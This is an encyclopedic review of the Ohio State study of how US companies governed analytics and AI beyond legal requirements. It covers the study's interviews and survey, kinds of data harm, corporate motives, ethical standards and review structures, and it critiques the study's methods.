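# The Ohio State Business Data Ethics Study: How Companies Governed Analytics and AI Beyond the Law

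## What the study asked, whom it studied and how

The Ohio State business data ethics study was about how US companies governed their use of advanced analytics and artificial intelligence (AI) where the law left them free to choose. Advanced analytics means computer techniques, including machine learning, that find patterns in large data sets and use those patterns to predict or decide. Between September 2017 and January 2020, Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State University, and his colleagues interviewed 23 people who managed the ethical risks of these techniques or advised companies about them, and then surveyed a wider group of companies. *Business Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the results.

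In the study, "business data ethics" means how a company decides how far to go beyond legal minimums in using data and AI, and how it tries to get there. Most companies now call this work AI ethics or responsible AI management. The study's questions used "big data analytics", the common term at the time, but the researchers later preferred "advanced analytics and AI".

### Why privacy law was not enough

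Companies had traditionally relied on privacy law to determine which uses of personal data were acceptable. That law, which is based on the Fair Information Practices, generally requires a company to notify people before it collects their data, give them some choice, and use the data only for the stated purpose. If the person agrees, the company can regard what it does with the data as legitimate.

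Inference undermines this arrangement. In a much-cited case, the retailer Target analyzed purchase histories to work out which customers were probably pregnant, and sent them advertisements for baby goods. The customers had knowingly disclosed what they bought, but not that they were pregnant. In *Data Ethics*, an article for risk managers, Hirsch (2019) concluded that people who share surface information cannot know what else they are revealing, and so cannot make a meaningful choice about sharing it.

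Interviewees also described practical difficulties with getting consent. A company that does advanced analytics typically combines data from several sources into a very large data set and only then looks for correlations. It may be several steps removed from whoever first collected the data, with no realistic way to go back and ask permission. It also cannot state a purpose in advance, because it does not yet know what it will find. Any consent it sought would have to cover, as one interviewee put it, "everything that we possibly ever might want to do with this data".

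US privacy law also applied to certain sectors and left others, such as social media, search engines and data brokers, lightly regulated. It generally covered only information that identifies a person, but analysts can find patterns in data stripped of identities and base predictions on them. Individual consent offers little protection against harms to groups, such as bias or widening inequality.

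This argument concerns American law as it stood before 2020. Hirsch acknowledged in a podcast interview, CyberWire's *The attempted insurrection, Congressional cybersecurity, and data ethics* (2021), that privacy law contains more than notice and choice. Other laws also apply. An employer that inferred a worker's pregnancy and discriminated on that basis would probably break employment law, as Hirsch and colleagues note, although such conduct would be very hard to detect. The law therefore left much to companies' own judgment, but less on discrimination than on, say, manipulation.

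### The questions and the gap in the literature

The team asked three questions. What threats did leading companies think their use of analytics and AI created for other people? Why did some of them reduce those threats when the law did not yet require it? And what standards, staff, procedures and technical tools did they use to do so?

Many ethical principles and proposals for law on the subject had already been published, but they contained little about what companies were actually doing. Hirsch and colleagues cite a review by Anna Jobin and others that counted 84 sets of ethical principles, with recurring themes such as transparency, justice and privacy, but argue that principles this general seldom settle a case. For example, a manager could invoke the principle of doing good either for or against a lender's decision to cut the credit of customers who had paid for marriage counseling.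 The legal proposals were to extend due process to automated decisions, to make companies that hold personal data owe duties of loyalty to the people it describes, or to require impact assessments.

The gap was real but narrower than this summary of the literature suggests. Scholars had already studied how companies manage privacy, as the authors acknowledge. They also cite one of the few contemporary accounts of AI governance in practice, Moss and Metcalf's *Ethics Owners* (2020), which combined interviews in Silicon Valley with direct observation. Taylor and Dencik, whose *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020) is not cited in the book's introduction, had done fieldwork and interviews at technology firms between 2014 and 2019. The Ohio State study added a survey alongside the interviews and a focus on management: who decides, by what test and through what procedure.

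### The team and its funding

Hirsch recruited colleagues from four other disciplines: the sociologists Timothy Bartley and Davon Norris, the business operations scholar Aravind Chandrasekaran, the computer scientist Srinivasan Parthasarathy and the philosopher Piers Norris Turner. Bartley had studied private regulation in global supply chains, which bears directly on why companies restrain themselves.

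The study's funding came from Ohio State's Program on Data and Governance, which Hirsch directs; a grant from the Risk Institute at the university's business school, where he was a research fellow; and a gift from Facebook, now Meta. The acknowledgements list the gift but not its size or any conditions. Social media was among the industries in the interview sample, but interviewees are identified only by number, so a reader cannot tell whether they included Facebook employees.

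There is little sign that the gift softened the findings. The study describes the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy used Facebook users' data to target voters, as the highest-profile breach of data ethics, and it concedes that companies' efforts may be inadequate. In the CyberWire interview, Hirsch called for regulation that would draw lines between acceptable and unacceptable uses of data, a position a technology company would not pay to promote. If the funding had an influence, it was more likely on the choice of subject, because a donor would be more comfortable with a study of how willing companies govern themselves than with a study of the harm its products cause.

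### The interviews

The researchers began with people prominent in managing the risks of analytics whom they knew or could reach through their own networks. They then asked each interviewee to suggest others, a method known as snowball sampling. This method suits studies of senior managers, who are hard to reach otherwise, but it tends to draw participants from one professional circle.

Some of the 23 interviewees worked for companies that used analytics and AI, and others advised such companies as lawyers, consultants or members of think tanks. Their titles included privacy officer, data ethics officer, counsel, compliance executive and partner. The industries included telecommunications, information technology, social media, pharmaceuticals, insurance and retail.

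The interviews ran from September 2017 to March 2019 and lasted 60 to 160 minutes, with an average of 75. All but one took place by telephone. The researchers worked from a common outline covering the risks of big data, the reasons for reducing them, the methods for doing so, any use of analytics purely for the social good, and the legal setting. They adjusted the outline depending on whether the person worked for a company, a law firm, a think tank or a consultancy. They then transcribed the interviews, sorted the material by topic and read it closely for recurring themes.

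### The survey

The team used the interviews to shape the survey questions. It again reached senior managers through intermediaries, this time five trade associations and think tanks that dealt with data and privacy: the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Future of Privacy Forum, the Information Accountability Foundation, and the Software and Information Industry Association. These organizations sent an online questionnaire to 246 member companies and a reminder a week later. Companies that belonged to more than one organization received a single link.

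Between November 2019 and January 2020 the team received 51 responses, about one for every five companies approached. Only 24 were complete. Hirsch and colleagues base their published results on a "core sample" of the 31 respondents who answered the question about whether their company had a policy on the risks of analytics. Twenty-two of them finished the questionnaire.

The core sample is about an eighth of the companies approached. Thirteen respondents (41.9 percent) came from information technology, five each from communications, financial services and industrial companies, and three from healthcare. Large companies were well represented, as expected from the membership of the five bodies. The biggest group, roughly 30 percent, had more than 40,000 employees or more than $15 billion in revenue, though almost half of the sample had fewer than 10,000 employees.

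Percentages from a sample this small need to be read with care, because one respondent in the core sample accounts for about three percentage points. A comparison between industries would involve only three healthcare companies and 13 technology companies. In an essay for the website of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, Hirsch wrote that the team had surveyed "fifty more" practitioners after its 23 interviews. About that many people answered at least one question, but the published figures are based on fewer respondents.

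### From observation to the social license

The team used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what they observe rather than starting with a hypothesis to test. They use existing theory to decide where to look first. They then sort their material into categories, check how well the categories account for it, revise the categories and return to the material, until they reach the most plausible explanation they can find.

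Hirsch and colleagues drew their explanation from environmental research, where scholars had long asked why some firms go "beyond compliance" and cut pollution further than the law demands. One answer is that a company needs a "social license to operate", meaning enough public acceptance to do business easily. No authority issues this license, and a company can lose it without breaking any law, when customers leave, employees object, journalists investigate or regulators lose patience. Hirsch and colleagues argue that in an economy built on personal data, the license increasingly depends on how a company uses analytics and AI.

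As the study uses the term, a company can practice "data ethics" without adopting any moral philosophy. Hirsch described this in 2019 as risk management, in which a company reduces the danger to other people in order to reduce the danger to itself. Such a company therefore has the most reason to act on harms that outsiders would notice and resent, which are not necessarily the most serious ones.

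The team may not have reached this view from the material alone. Hirsch had taught environmental law before he turned to privacy, and the publications listed in his faculty profile, Moritz College of Law's *Dennis Hirsch, B.A., J.D*, include a 2006 chapter on whether privacy regulation is the environmental law of the information age. He had been drawing the parallel for more than a decade before the first interview. He also published the risk-management reading in November 2019, the month the survey opened, so the survey responses cannot have suggested it. The interpretation may still be right, since several interviewees made the comparison with corporate social responsibility in similar terms or described motives that fit it. But another team might have organized the same transcripts differently, for instance around the professional interests of privacy officers whose field was expanding.

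### What the design could not show

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. They say that both samples are small and subject to selection bias, that companies that join privacy-focused organizations probably present a more optimistic picture than a random sample would, and that they cannot make strong claims. Hirsch told CyberWire that the team had sought out recognized leaders, who were not necessarily representative of companies that use these technologies. The findings therefore describe American companies that were more attentive to data ethics around 2018, and provide no estimate of how common any practice was.

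The authors also accept that they saw companies from the viewpoint of senior staff. A privacy officer can explain a review procedure without knowing whether engineers follow it, and the study has no evidence from engineers. Observation like Moss and Metcalf's can reveal some of the gaps between a policy and daily work. The team also did not assess whether any standard or procedure reduced harm. They present their findings as the state of the art and expressly decline to call them best practice.

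Two further problems receive less attention. First, most of the interviewees were describing programs that they ran or had advised on, so they had reason to present them as serious, and anonymity only partly removes that pressure. Second, the team drew on the interviews to write the survey and sent it to much the same professional community. The consistency about risks that Hirsch and colleagues find "striking" between interviewees and survey respondents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent samples would be.

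### Three publications

The results came out in stages. *Corporate Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2019), an interim paper dated September 10, 2019, offered first observations and quotations from the interviews, with hypotheses about why the field was developing and why companies approached it differently. It had eight authors, including Keir Lamont and Christina Drummond, who were not among the six authors of the later book. Turner said at the time that companies that go beyond legal compliance "struggle to figure out what they are supposed to do" (Center for Ethics and Human Values, *Director Piers Turner co-author of new article on corporate data ethics*).

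The final report, the Program on Data and Governance's *Business Data Ethics* (2020), followed on October 2, 2020, along with the survey results and a series of five webinars. The invitation recommended the webinars to businesses interested in "best practices", a stronger claim than the research could support. In February 2021 the report won an honorable mention in an award scheme for privacy papers run by the Future of Privacy Forum, one of the five bodies that had distributed the survey. The book appeared in November 2023 with a 2024 copyright date, and its preface presents the findings as a snapshot of a field at a formative point.

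The dates differ across the three versions. The interim abstract places the interviews in 2018–2019, as does the final report's executive summary, quoted in Translational Data Analytics Institute's *TDAI faculty recognized for privacy paper* (2021). The book's methods chapter says they began in September 2017. The earlier start is more credible, since Hirsch wrote in November 2019 that the university had launched the study two years before. The book is also internally inconsistent, since its introduction dates the whole project to 2017–2019 but the survey ran into January 2020. The interim abstract describes the survey as "ongoing" two months before the first responses came in, presumably because the team was still preparing it.

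The definition of the subject also changed between the executive summary and the book. The executive summary defines data ethics management as a company's governance of the threats that its own analytics and AI pose to individuals, society and the company itself, which would include steps the law requires. The book's definition makes going beyond the law the central element. This matters more now than it did in 2020, because a practice such as an impact assessment no longer counts as data ethics under that definition once a legislature makes it compulsory.

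## What interviewees said about harms, motives and ethical standards

CompuCredit, an American company that marketed credit cards to people with poor credit ratings, wanted to know which cardholders were likely to default. It found that past defaulters had used their cards more often than other customers at pawnshops, massage parlors and marriage counselors, so it cut the credit limits of current customers who made such payments. Hirsch and colleagues open their book with this case because the law did not appear to forbid the practice, yet people could reasonably disagree about whether it was right.

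The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued CompuCredit in June 2008. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the scoring model also penalized payments for personal counseling, tire repairs, bars and pool halls, as well as cash advances, which the company had advertised as a benefit of the card. Sometimes the company lowered a limit below what the customer already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it.

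The FTC charged that CompuCredit deceived consumers about its scoring model by offering credit "up to" a stated amount without adequately disclosing that certain purchases could reduce it. The agency did not argue that scoring people by where they shopped was itself unlawful. CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting a violation. The FTC (2008) estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in credits reversing fees. The terms it announced required clearer disclosure and prohibited misrepresentation but did not ban the scoring. CompuCredit's general counsel had defended such models to BusinessWeek as "commonplace across the industry", according to the blog Hitched (2008).

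Hirsch and colleagues describe the practice as legal in itself, but the case did not test that. The model might have been discriminatory if people of one race or sex made the penalized purchases more often, but the FTC brought no charge on that point. Hirsch and colleagues also write that the company cut credit limits in half. The complaint gives no figure for these cuts. The figure may come from a separate practice described in the complaint, in which the company withheld half of the advertised limit from new cardholders until the fourth month.

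A lender with fewer defaults can offer more cards, at lower rates, to people who would otherwise get none, and a lower limit may keep a struggling customer out of deeper debt. But the policy also penalizes people for trying to save their marriages. If customers learn of it, some may avoid counseling, which would hurt their spouses and children too.

### Nine kinds of harm

The researchers sorted the interviewees' concerns into nine kinds of harm: privacy violations, manipulation, bias against legally protected groups, greater imbalances of power, error, opacity, loss of jobs, pressure to conform, and deliberate misuse. Only one interviewee described the pressure to conform, and the researchers quote no one in their discussion of power imbalances.

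Interviewees distinguished between degrees of privacy intrusion. One thought it "creepy" that Facebook had worked out which of its users were Jewish and sent them greetings for the Jewish New Year. The same person described a more serious case, in which companies inferred that some teenagers were gay and sent them advertising that revealed this to their parents. Another interviewee was concerned about lost opportunities and gave the example of a smart toothbrush maker under economic pressure to sell brushing data to insurers, who could use it to infer a household's risk of heart disease.

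The Cambridge Analytica affair was a case of manipulation. The consultancy inferred the personality types of 87 million Facebook users from their "likes" and designed political advertisements to appeal to each type. Hirsch wrote in 2019 that this may have swayed the 2016 presidential election, but offered no evidence that it did. Interviewees found ordinary marketing harder to judge. A retail executive told marketing staff that they were safe as long as they felt they were persuading customers, but should stop and talk if they felt they were manipulating them. This rule depends on marketers noticing the difference in their own work.

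Bias seemed to be the interviewees' top concern, or close to it. The standard example was a tool Amazon built to sort job applications. As Hirsch describes it, Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of current employees, most of whom were men. The tool learned to reject applicants who had attended a women's college or played on a women's team, and Amazon abandoned it before putting it into use.

Interviewees were less sure what to do when the data accurately reflected an unequal society. One example is whether a company should advertise certain well-paid jobs equally to women and men if women showed less interest in them online. One interviewee's data scientists said they could build the system either way, but wanted someone to tell them when a prediction counted as discrimination. Removing such a pattern can make a model less accurate, so the data scientists could not treat its removal as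 a simple technical fix.

One interviewee illustrated opacity with the government's No Fly List. Travelers on the list cannot find out why they are there. The cause might be one system's mistaken inference about them, which other systems then used to make further inferences. If a company passes over an employee because of a prediction, the employee likewise cannot see the data or challenge the result. Human managers make mistakes too, but Hirsch and colleagues argue that managers' decisions are easier to question.

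One interviewee, whose company worked with the military and intelligence agencies, said its greatest risk was that an error in its analysis would get someone killed. The same person feared that driverless cars would put truckers and cab drivers out of work before society could adapt. Another expected people who knew they were being watched to start behaving as they thought was expected of them. As an example of a harm involving power, the researchers described a seller that works out the most each customer would pay and charges that amount.

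The possibility of deliberate misuse led companies to consider which customers to serve. One company debated whether to sell technology to buyers who might help the Chinese government build facial recognition to identify members of the Uighur minority. US export rules still allowed the sale at the time. At another company, an employee objected to working for a cosmetics manufacturer, arguing that its business was to make women feel bad about how they looked. An ethics manager could at least recommend refusing a sale, whereas no single company could decide what should happen to displaced drivers.

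### Why companies did more than the law required

Interviewees often put reputation and trust among their most important motives. One lawyer would tell clients that a plan was legal but likely to produce a damaging article in the New York Times. Companies sought the trust of different groups. A retailer asked whether a use of data put the customer first, while other companies wanted to stay on good terms with regulators. An interviewee whose company sold to other businesses said that consumers do not read privacy policies, but that a business signing a contract worth millions reads every word.

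Companies also expected regulation. The Cambridge Analytica affair was recent, and Congress was considering several privacy bills. Some hoped to make a strict law unnecessary by showing that industry could restrain itself. Others expected a law and wanted to offer legislators a workable model, or to adapt at lower cost than their competitors. Companies with these different aims could run similar programs but lobby very differently.

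For companies that handled Europeans' data, some of this work overlapped with existing legal duties. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process personal data without consent if its "legitimate interests" outweigh the person's rights. One interviewee saw little difference between that analysis and weighing the benefits and risks of a big data project.

Recruitment mattered most to companies that depended on scarce engineers and data scientists, who could leave an employer whose conduct offended them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to interpret drone imagery, and Google announced it would end its involvement. The effect of such pressure varied. Within months, Microsoft and Amazon said they were willing to work on AI for the Pentagon.

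A less obvious motive was to make decisions faster and so use more data. A consultant used the term "reticence risk" for the value a company loses when it cannot decide whether a use of data is acceptable. Lawyers, engineers and managers each have an opinion, nobody has the authority or the method to reconcile them, and the most cautious opinion prevails. A clear review procedure would let companies approve acceptable projects as well as stop bad ones. The consultant said some companies used only 30 or 40 percent of their data or its value, but this is a rough impression from someone who helped companies set up such procedures and so had a commercial reason to see the problem as large.

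Surprisingly many interviewees spoke of competitive advantage. Some said that a good name attracted customers. Others had found that asking about harm helped them find features that customers would simply dislike. One manager presented ethics reviews to colleagues as product improvement, because teams that heard the word "ethics" assumed they had done something wrong.

Hirsch and colleagues warn that data ethics managers "likely have a vested interest" in believing that their work makes the company more successful, and they draw no conclusion about whether it does. The warning also applies to what these managers said about reputation and recruitment. The researchers had no sales or staffing records to check any of these claims.

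The last motive was company values. Several interviewees insisted that their employers cared about doing right whether or not it benefited the company, and one said this was not a marketing pitch. In his essay for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, Hirsch wrote that some companies act on values instilled by a founder or chief executive, but that most believe data ethics helps their competitiveness and profits. The book also treats the motives as mainly strategic, but says the interviews cannot show which mattered most.

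That caution is justified. Managers had reason to make their programs look principled, but a manager who cares about the harm may also have learned to talk about customers and profit because that persuades colleagues.

### Formal principles and informal standards

A company that goes beyond the law needs a way to tell acceptable uses of data from unacceptable ones. Fourteen of the 23 interviewees worked for companies that used analytics, and only three of those 14 referred to formal principles when they explained how their companies made decisions. The other 11 described informal standards, meaning intuitive tests of whether a use of data seemed right. The researchers had expected companies to apply published ethical principles.

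Lawyers at a leading technology company first applied what they called the "ear test", asking themselves whether a proposal sounded sensible from a legal, ethical and business standpoint. Only sensitive projects that passed went on to the full review board. Another interviewee's company asked whether people found an idea creepy and whether they wanted to live in the world it would create. The interviewee called the creepiness standard undefined but universally understood. Others asked what their mother or grandmother would think, or how the story would look in a newspaper.

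Hirsch and colleagues find two ideas behind these tests. One is to stay within what customers, regulators and the public expect. The other is the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would want them to treat you. The researchers themselves applied the Golden Rule label to questions such as whether a manager would want the same thing to happen to their child.

Managers had practical reasons to prefer such tests. Terms like "justice" and "autonomy" can lead to long debates, and one privacy leader feared "analysis paralysis" if every employee became a philosopher. Few employees had any training in ethics, but anyone could ask how they would feel as the customer. The tests also suited the companies' motives. If a company wants people to trust it, asking what they would object to is a direct way to find out how it might lose that trust.

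The same features make the tests hard to teach or to apply consistently. A new employee cannot learn someone else's sense of what is creepy from a document, and two experienced managers may disagree with neither able to show that the other is wrong. The Golden Rule works badly when the people deciding live very differently from the people affected. Expectations also change, partly because of what companies do. One lawyer described introducing unfamiliar uses of data gradually, so that customers and regulators could adjust until a new norm developed. A practice that failed the creepiness test one year could pass it a few years later only because people had become used to it.

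The contrast between the three companies and the 11 is also less sharp than it looks. Hirsch and colleagues describe two of the principle-based companies at length, and both also used informal tests. A manager at a healthcare company wanted to replace "does this feel right?" with a written code based on the principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Because these principles would mean little to a data scientist, the manager turned them into questions, including whether the scientists felt right about what they were doing.

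The other company, the Silicon Valley firm that asked whether an idea was creepy, had also adopted a few basic principles, including a promise never to support work that represses speech. Its ethics team then had to consider whether the promise ruled out helping European police investigate hate speech, which is a crime in some countries. The company and its outside advisers tried to turn its principles into questions that staff could reuse for any project, but gave up when the list reached 34 pages.

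Narrow prohibitions worked better. One retailer refused to accept data on customers' ethnicity from outside suppliers. Other companies would not sell customer data to the government, or would not use data collected for advertising for any other purpose. Rules like these are easy to follow, but they only cover situations somebody has already thought of. One interviewee said broad principles were still useful because they prompted employees to notice problems they would otherwise miss while pursuing a short-term business goal.

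### Scoring benefits and risks

A few interviewees preferred a more structured method, borrowed from risk management. The consultant who spoke of reticence risk helped companies calculate a net score for each project. They estimated the benefits, estimated the risks, reduced the risk figure to reflect any safeguards, and subtracted the result from the benefits. The Future of Privacy Forum had recommended much the same steps in a 2014 report, which advised companies to drop a project if the remaining risks outweighed the benefits and otherwise to proceed.

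This method requires a company to write down who might be hurt, including people who are not its customers, and to consider safeguards before it decides. It does not set how much weight each harm should have. CompuCredit could have estimated in dollars what it would save on defaults, but it had no comparable figure for the harm to a couple who stopped going to counseling, and whoever chose that figure would largely determine the answer. Hirsch and colleagues accept that a company still has to fall back on principles, public expectations or intuition to decide how much risk is acceptable.

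### Building policy from past decisions

Hirsch and colleagues call company policy the "missing middle layer" between broad principles and gut feeling. Senior managers can write this policy in advance, but it can also develop from individual decisions, as common law develops from judges' rulings.

A pharmaceutical company came closest to this. Its employees checked the company's rules on data before starting a project. If the rules were unclear, they asked a colleague trained to deal with gray areas, and the company added the answer to the rules. The healthcare company also kept a record of its decisions, and could handle a proposal quickly if it resembled one from a few months before.

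At the Silicon Valley company that had abandoned its list of questions, the same interviewee doubted that staff recorded their decisions in enough detail to reuse them. People also left often, taking their knowledge of earlier cases with them. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that companies in heavily regulated industries may already have had systems for storing and retrieving rulings. This is only a plausible guess, because there were so few companies to compare. The researchers expected more companies to build up policy from past decisions as the field matured.

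Precedent also has a weakness that the authors do not discuss at any length. If a manager made the first decision on instinct, recording it turns that instinct into a rule. Courts have appeals and ways to overturn earlier rulings, and a company that relies on its own precedents would need something similar.

### The credit card case under each approach

A formal principle of transparency would settle one part of the CompuCredit case by requiring the company to tell customers that their purchases could lower their credit limits. But the FTC's deception charge already covered that point, and the company could have disclosed the scoring and continued it. Formal principles conflict on whether the company should have cut the limits at all. A lower limit might benefit a customer by preventing a default and still be unjust if the reason is a visit to a marriage counselor.

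Informal standards make it easy to judge whether a lender should penalize customers for paying for marriage counseling. Most managers would expect their grandmother to disapprove, and would not want a lender to treat them that way. Payments to pawnshops and massage parlors are harder to judge, because many people would mind less if a lender penalized them, although the statistical evidence against them is of the same kind. These standards therefore tend to measure how respectable a purchase seems, and a well-paid manager may struggle to imagine needing a pawnshop. They also direct attention to the customer who loses credit, and away from other borrowers who might pay more if defaults rose.

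Once the company had decided a first case, it could use that precedent to settle later ones, provided it had recorded its reasons. Suppose it decided to ignore payments for marriage counseling because a lender should not discourage people from seeking help. The same reason would apply to payments for personal counseling, but not to payments at pawnshops or tire shops. If instead the reason was that customers do not expect their choice of shop to affect their credit, the company would have to ignore payments to every merchant on the FTC's list and give up that part of its model.

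## What interviewees said about who decides and how

At most of the companies interviewed, a chief privacy officer or another privacy manager handled data ethics. "We've become the de facto ethics team," one privacy leader said. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that companies made this choice more by default than by design. For years the main risk in holding personal data had been a breach of privacy, so employees were used to taking questions about data to the privacy office, and they kept doing so when the questions were about bias or manipulation.

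Other companies gave the work to their lawyers, who already checked uses of data in every part of the business. One interviewee's team had moved from the compliance department to the legal department. Lawyers were used to judging risks without a clear answer, while compliance staff expected clear rules and tended to think in checklists.

### From privacy officer to data ethics officer

While the interviews were under way, a few companies created a new post, the data ethics officer. A privacy officer generally deals with information that identifies a person and makes sure the company obeys privacy law. A data ethics officer deals with any data about people that could be used to harm them, even with the names removed, and with harms such as bias, manipulation and lost jobs. The data ethics officer tries to keep the trust of customers and others, which may take more than obeying the law.

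One chief executive told an incoming officer, "I want compliance out of your title." The officer said the change made it easier to work with product teams. The teams had treated privacy review as something to get past, but they understood why customers' trust mattered and began to design for it. At another company, the strategy office, rather than the legal, privacy or compliance staff, had pushed for a data ethics function.

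A third company hired philosophers. When it debated whether to build encrypted messaging that no government could read, its lawyers looked at the legal implications and its engineers wanted something fast that worked. The philosophers asked what government is for and what would happen if people could communicate beyond its reach.

One officer had just renamed a program that the company had been describing as ethical data use for about five years, so a new name does not prove that the work has changed. A company also cannot identify every harm by looking for lost trust, because people whose data it bought from a broker may never have heard of it.

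### One project in two systems

Hirsch and colleagues describe two systems, "streamlined" and "deliberative", for finding and settling doubtful cases. Suppose the smart toothbrush maker in one interviewee's example plans to sell customers' brushing data to health insurers.

In a streamlined system, a small central team looks for such plans by visiting the business units and asking developers what they are working on. A team member who heard about the sale could raise the problem immediately and suggest a change, such as selling only regional averages. If the case was too hard to settle there, a senior privacy or ethics official would decide, after speaking to the chief executive if necessary.

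This is quick, but the team might never hear about the plan. At the Silicon Valley company that gave up on its 34-page list of questions, 12 people covered 2,000 deployments around the world. One of them had flown 250,000 miles that year and called the team's search for problems "very spotty, and ad hoc". A small decision somewhere in millions of lines of code could have large effects, and the team had not worked out how to catch such decisions systematically.

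In a deliberative system, someone in the toothbrush unit would already be responsible for noticing the issue. One interviewee called this arrangement "hub and spokes". The spokes are junior privacy or ethics staff, typically not lawyers, who work in the business units and review projects against standards written by the central team, or hub. They settle simple cases themselves but would send a harder one, like the toothbrush sale, to a lawyer, who might pass it to a specialist at the hub and then to the data ethics committee. Another interviewee compared the process to an emergency room, where staff treat cuts and scrapes at once but send a broken bone to a doctor.

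One company reviewed about 800 projects a year. A security specialist, a lawyer and an engineer could approve a routine project quickly, while a very large or unfamiliar one might take two weeks and involve many more people.

The committee usually included people from legal, privacy, security, communications, data analytics and engineering, along with the business unit that proposed the project. Some companies added staff from government affairs or corporate social responsibility. For the toothbrush sale, the security specialist might ask whether an insurer could work out which household each record came from, and the communications manager might ask how customers would react if they learned of the sale.

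Committees generally worked by consensus. One interviewee did not want members to vote. Members discussed and adjusted a project until everyone was comfortable, which the interviewee said "always happens". If a group always reaches agreement, the last person to object may be under heavy pressure to give in, even though a consensus rule formally lets any member block a project. Hirsch and colleagues say that other committees decided by majority, but they give no example.

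Committees also differed in power. Some could cancel a project or a contract, while others could only make recommendations. If a committee could only recommend, the toothbrush unit could still sell the data after hearing its objections. The book's main example of a committee with real power is Microsoft's AETHER (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research) committee, which vetoed major sales and put limits on others.

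### Which companies chose which system

Most of the companies interviewed used something like the deliberative system. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that companies in heavily regulated industries, such as healthcare and finance, are more likely to deliberate because they can adapt procedures they already have for regulators. They suggest that Silicon Valley firms more often choose the streamlined system because they want to reach the market quickly. They present this as a hypothesis drawn from a "rather limited interview sample".

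The evidence for this hypothesis is even weaker than that phrase implies. The book says that several Silicon Valley companies used the streamlined system, but all its quotations and citations about touring the business units, deciding cases on the spot and going straight to the chief executive come from one interviewee, at the company with the 12-person team. Some committees were also in places the hypothesis would not predict. An interviewee who worked in the San Francisco Bay Area described the committee that debated selling technology that might reach the Chinese government. A retailer had another, which required unanimous agreement.

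Company size might explain the pattern as well as regulation does. Healthcare and pharmaceutical companies tend to be large and to have more business units than a small traveling team could cover. The 12-person team was already running into this problem as its company grew.

Hirsch and colleagues also expect deliberation to produce better decisions and to become faster as reviewers in the business units learn from earlier rulings. Both ideas are plausible, but the study did not compare the two systems' decisions.

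### Outside advisers and checklists

Some companies asked outsiders what they might have missed. The company with the 12-person team had a standing board of academics and privacy advocates, who signed confidentiality agreements so that staff could show them unreleased technology. The board also strengthened the team's position inside the company. "We needed backup," its leader said, meaning credible people the team could cite as agreeing with its analysis. This company had a streamlined system, although the authors associate such boards mainly with deliberation.

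Other companies called in experts only when a project was beyond their own staff's expertise. One search engine company asked a consumer panel whether it should let people share all their searches on Facebook. Sharing would have been voluntary, but the panel unanimously advised against offering the option because users would not foresee the harm it could do them. Outside boards can also fail, as when Google disbanded one in 2019, a week after creating it, because of the reaction to one of its members.

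Checklists were at an early stage, and no company could show the researchers one. The healthcare company that had turned its principles into questions planned to ask analysts those questions before they received data. Hirsch and colleagues refer readers to a checklist on fairness that Michael Madaio and others at Microsoft Research designed with 48 practitioners. It is almost six pages long and covers a product from the first idea to the updates after launch. Its questions include who might be affected, what harm they might suffer and whether the project should go ahead if the harm cannot be reduced. The practitioners warned that people can tick every box without thinking about the questions, and they wanted checklists to start conversations.

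### Suppliers and customers

Early corporate programs borrowed from the boards that review university research on human subjects. In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies set up similar boards for research on consumers, and one interviewee had this model in mind when designing a company's process. Others thought the model was too slow, because a month's delay can end a data project. The model also covered only the company's own actions.

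An interviewee said that one careless data supplier or processor could ruin the reputation of every company it worked with, and wanted each of them to meet a common standard of competence and ethics. Some companies therefore checked their suppliers, and a few checked their customers. For the toothbrush maker, checking customers would mean asking what the insurers planned to do with the data, as well as whether it had the right to sell the data. The book gives little detail on how companies made these checks or what they did when a partner failed one.

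### Technical tools

Interviewees described differential privacy as the standard technical method of protecting identities. It adds carefully measured random noise to the results of an analysis so that they are almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. Some companies used simpler rules. One would not share even a summary of a problem that fewer than five users had.

Several interviewees stressed that such tools do not make a use of data acceptable. A company could use differential privacy to study which data points indicate that someone is gay. The method would keep the company from identifying anyone in the data, but the research would still be objectionable. Similarly, the toothbrush maker could hide every household's identity and still help insurers charge more to people who brush badly.

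Other tools helped managers control or check what data scientists did. One company labeled data sets as low, medium or high risk for bias, and the label determined who had to approve their use. Another stored certain data separately so that it could not reach the systems that made credit decisions. Interviewees also wanted models that people could explain, but one argued that companies focused too much on explainability. This person thought a company could manage the risks of a model it did not fully understand if it had decided in advance what counted as failure and how it would respond. Tools for testing fairness were not yet widely used.

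### Research inside companies

The Ohio State team could not observe the gap between policy and engineers' daily work. On that gap, the book cites Waldman (2018), who argued in *Designing Without Privacy* that chief privacy officers may set policy at the top but cannot build privacy into a company's routines on their own.

Moss and Metcalf observed this work in Silicon Valley and called the people responsible for it "ethics owners". Product designers and engineers did not always see ethics as part of their own jobs, and some found the ethics owners annoying. The ethics owners found it easier to argue for changes that limited harm than for changes that would benefit users. They had data about their companies' users but little about other people the products affected. The companies' usual measures of success also missed much of what the ethics owners achieved. The ethics owners did not expect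 to resolve these tensions, and tried to improve products while protecting the company's profits. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) had already warned that the industry's older commitments, including its faith in markets and in technical solutions, could absorb its commitment to ethics.

Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) gives a much harsher account. A law professor and sociologist, Waldman spent nearly four years studying how technology companies handle privacy. He conducted 125 interviews and sat in on product design meetings, according to law professor Paul Ohm's Jotwell review (2022). ZDNET reports that he embedded himself in three companies, which he does not name.

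Waldman concluded that this privacy work rarely had more than a marginal effect on technology design. He did not blame the staff, many of whom cared about privacy. Managers controlled their budgets, reporting lines and assignments, and over time the staff came to see narrow tasks as their whole job. In *Plus ça change*, a review of the book, Cofone and Lalande note that companies often left privacy staff and lawyers out of product development because they seemed to lack technical skills or because colleagues thought they would hold up innovation.

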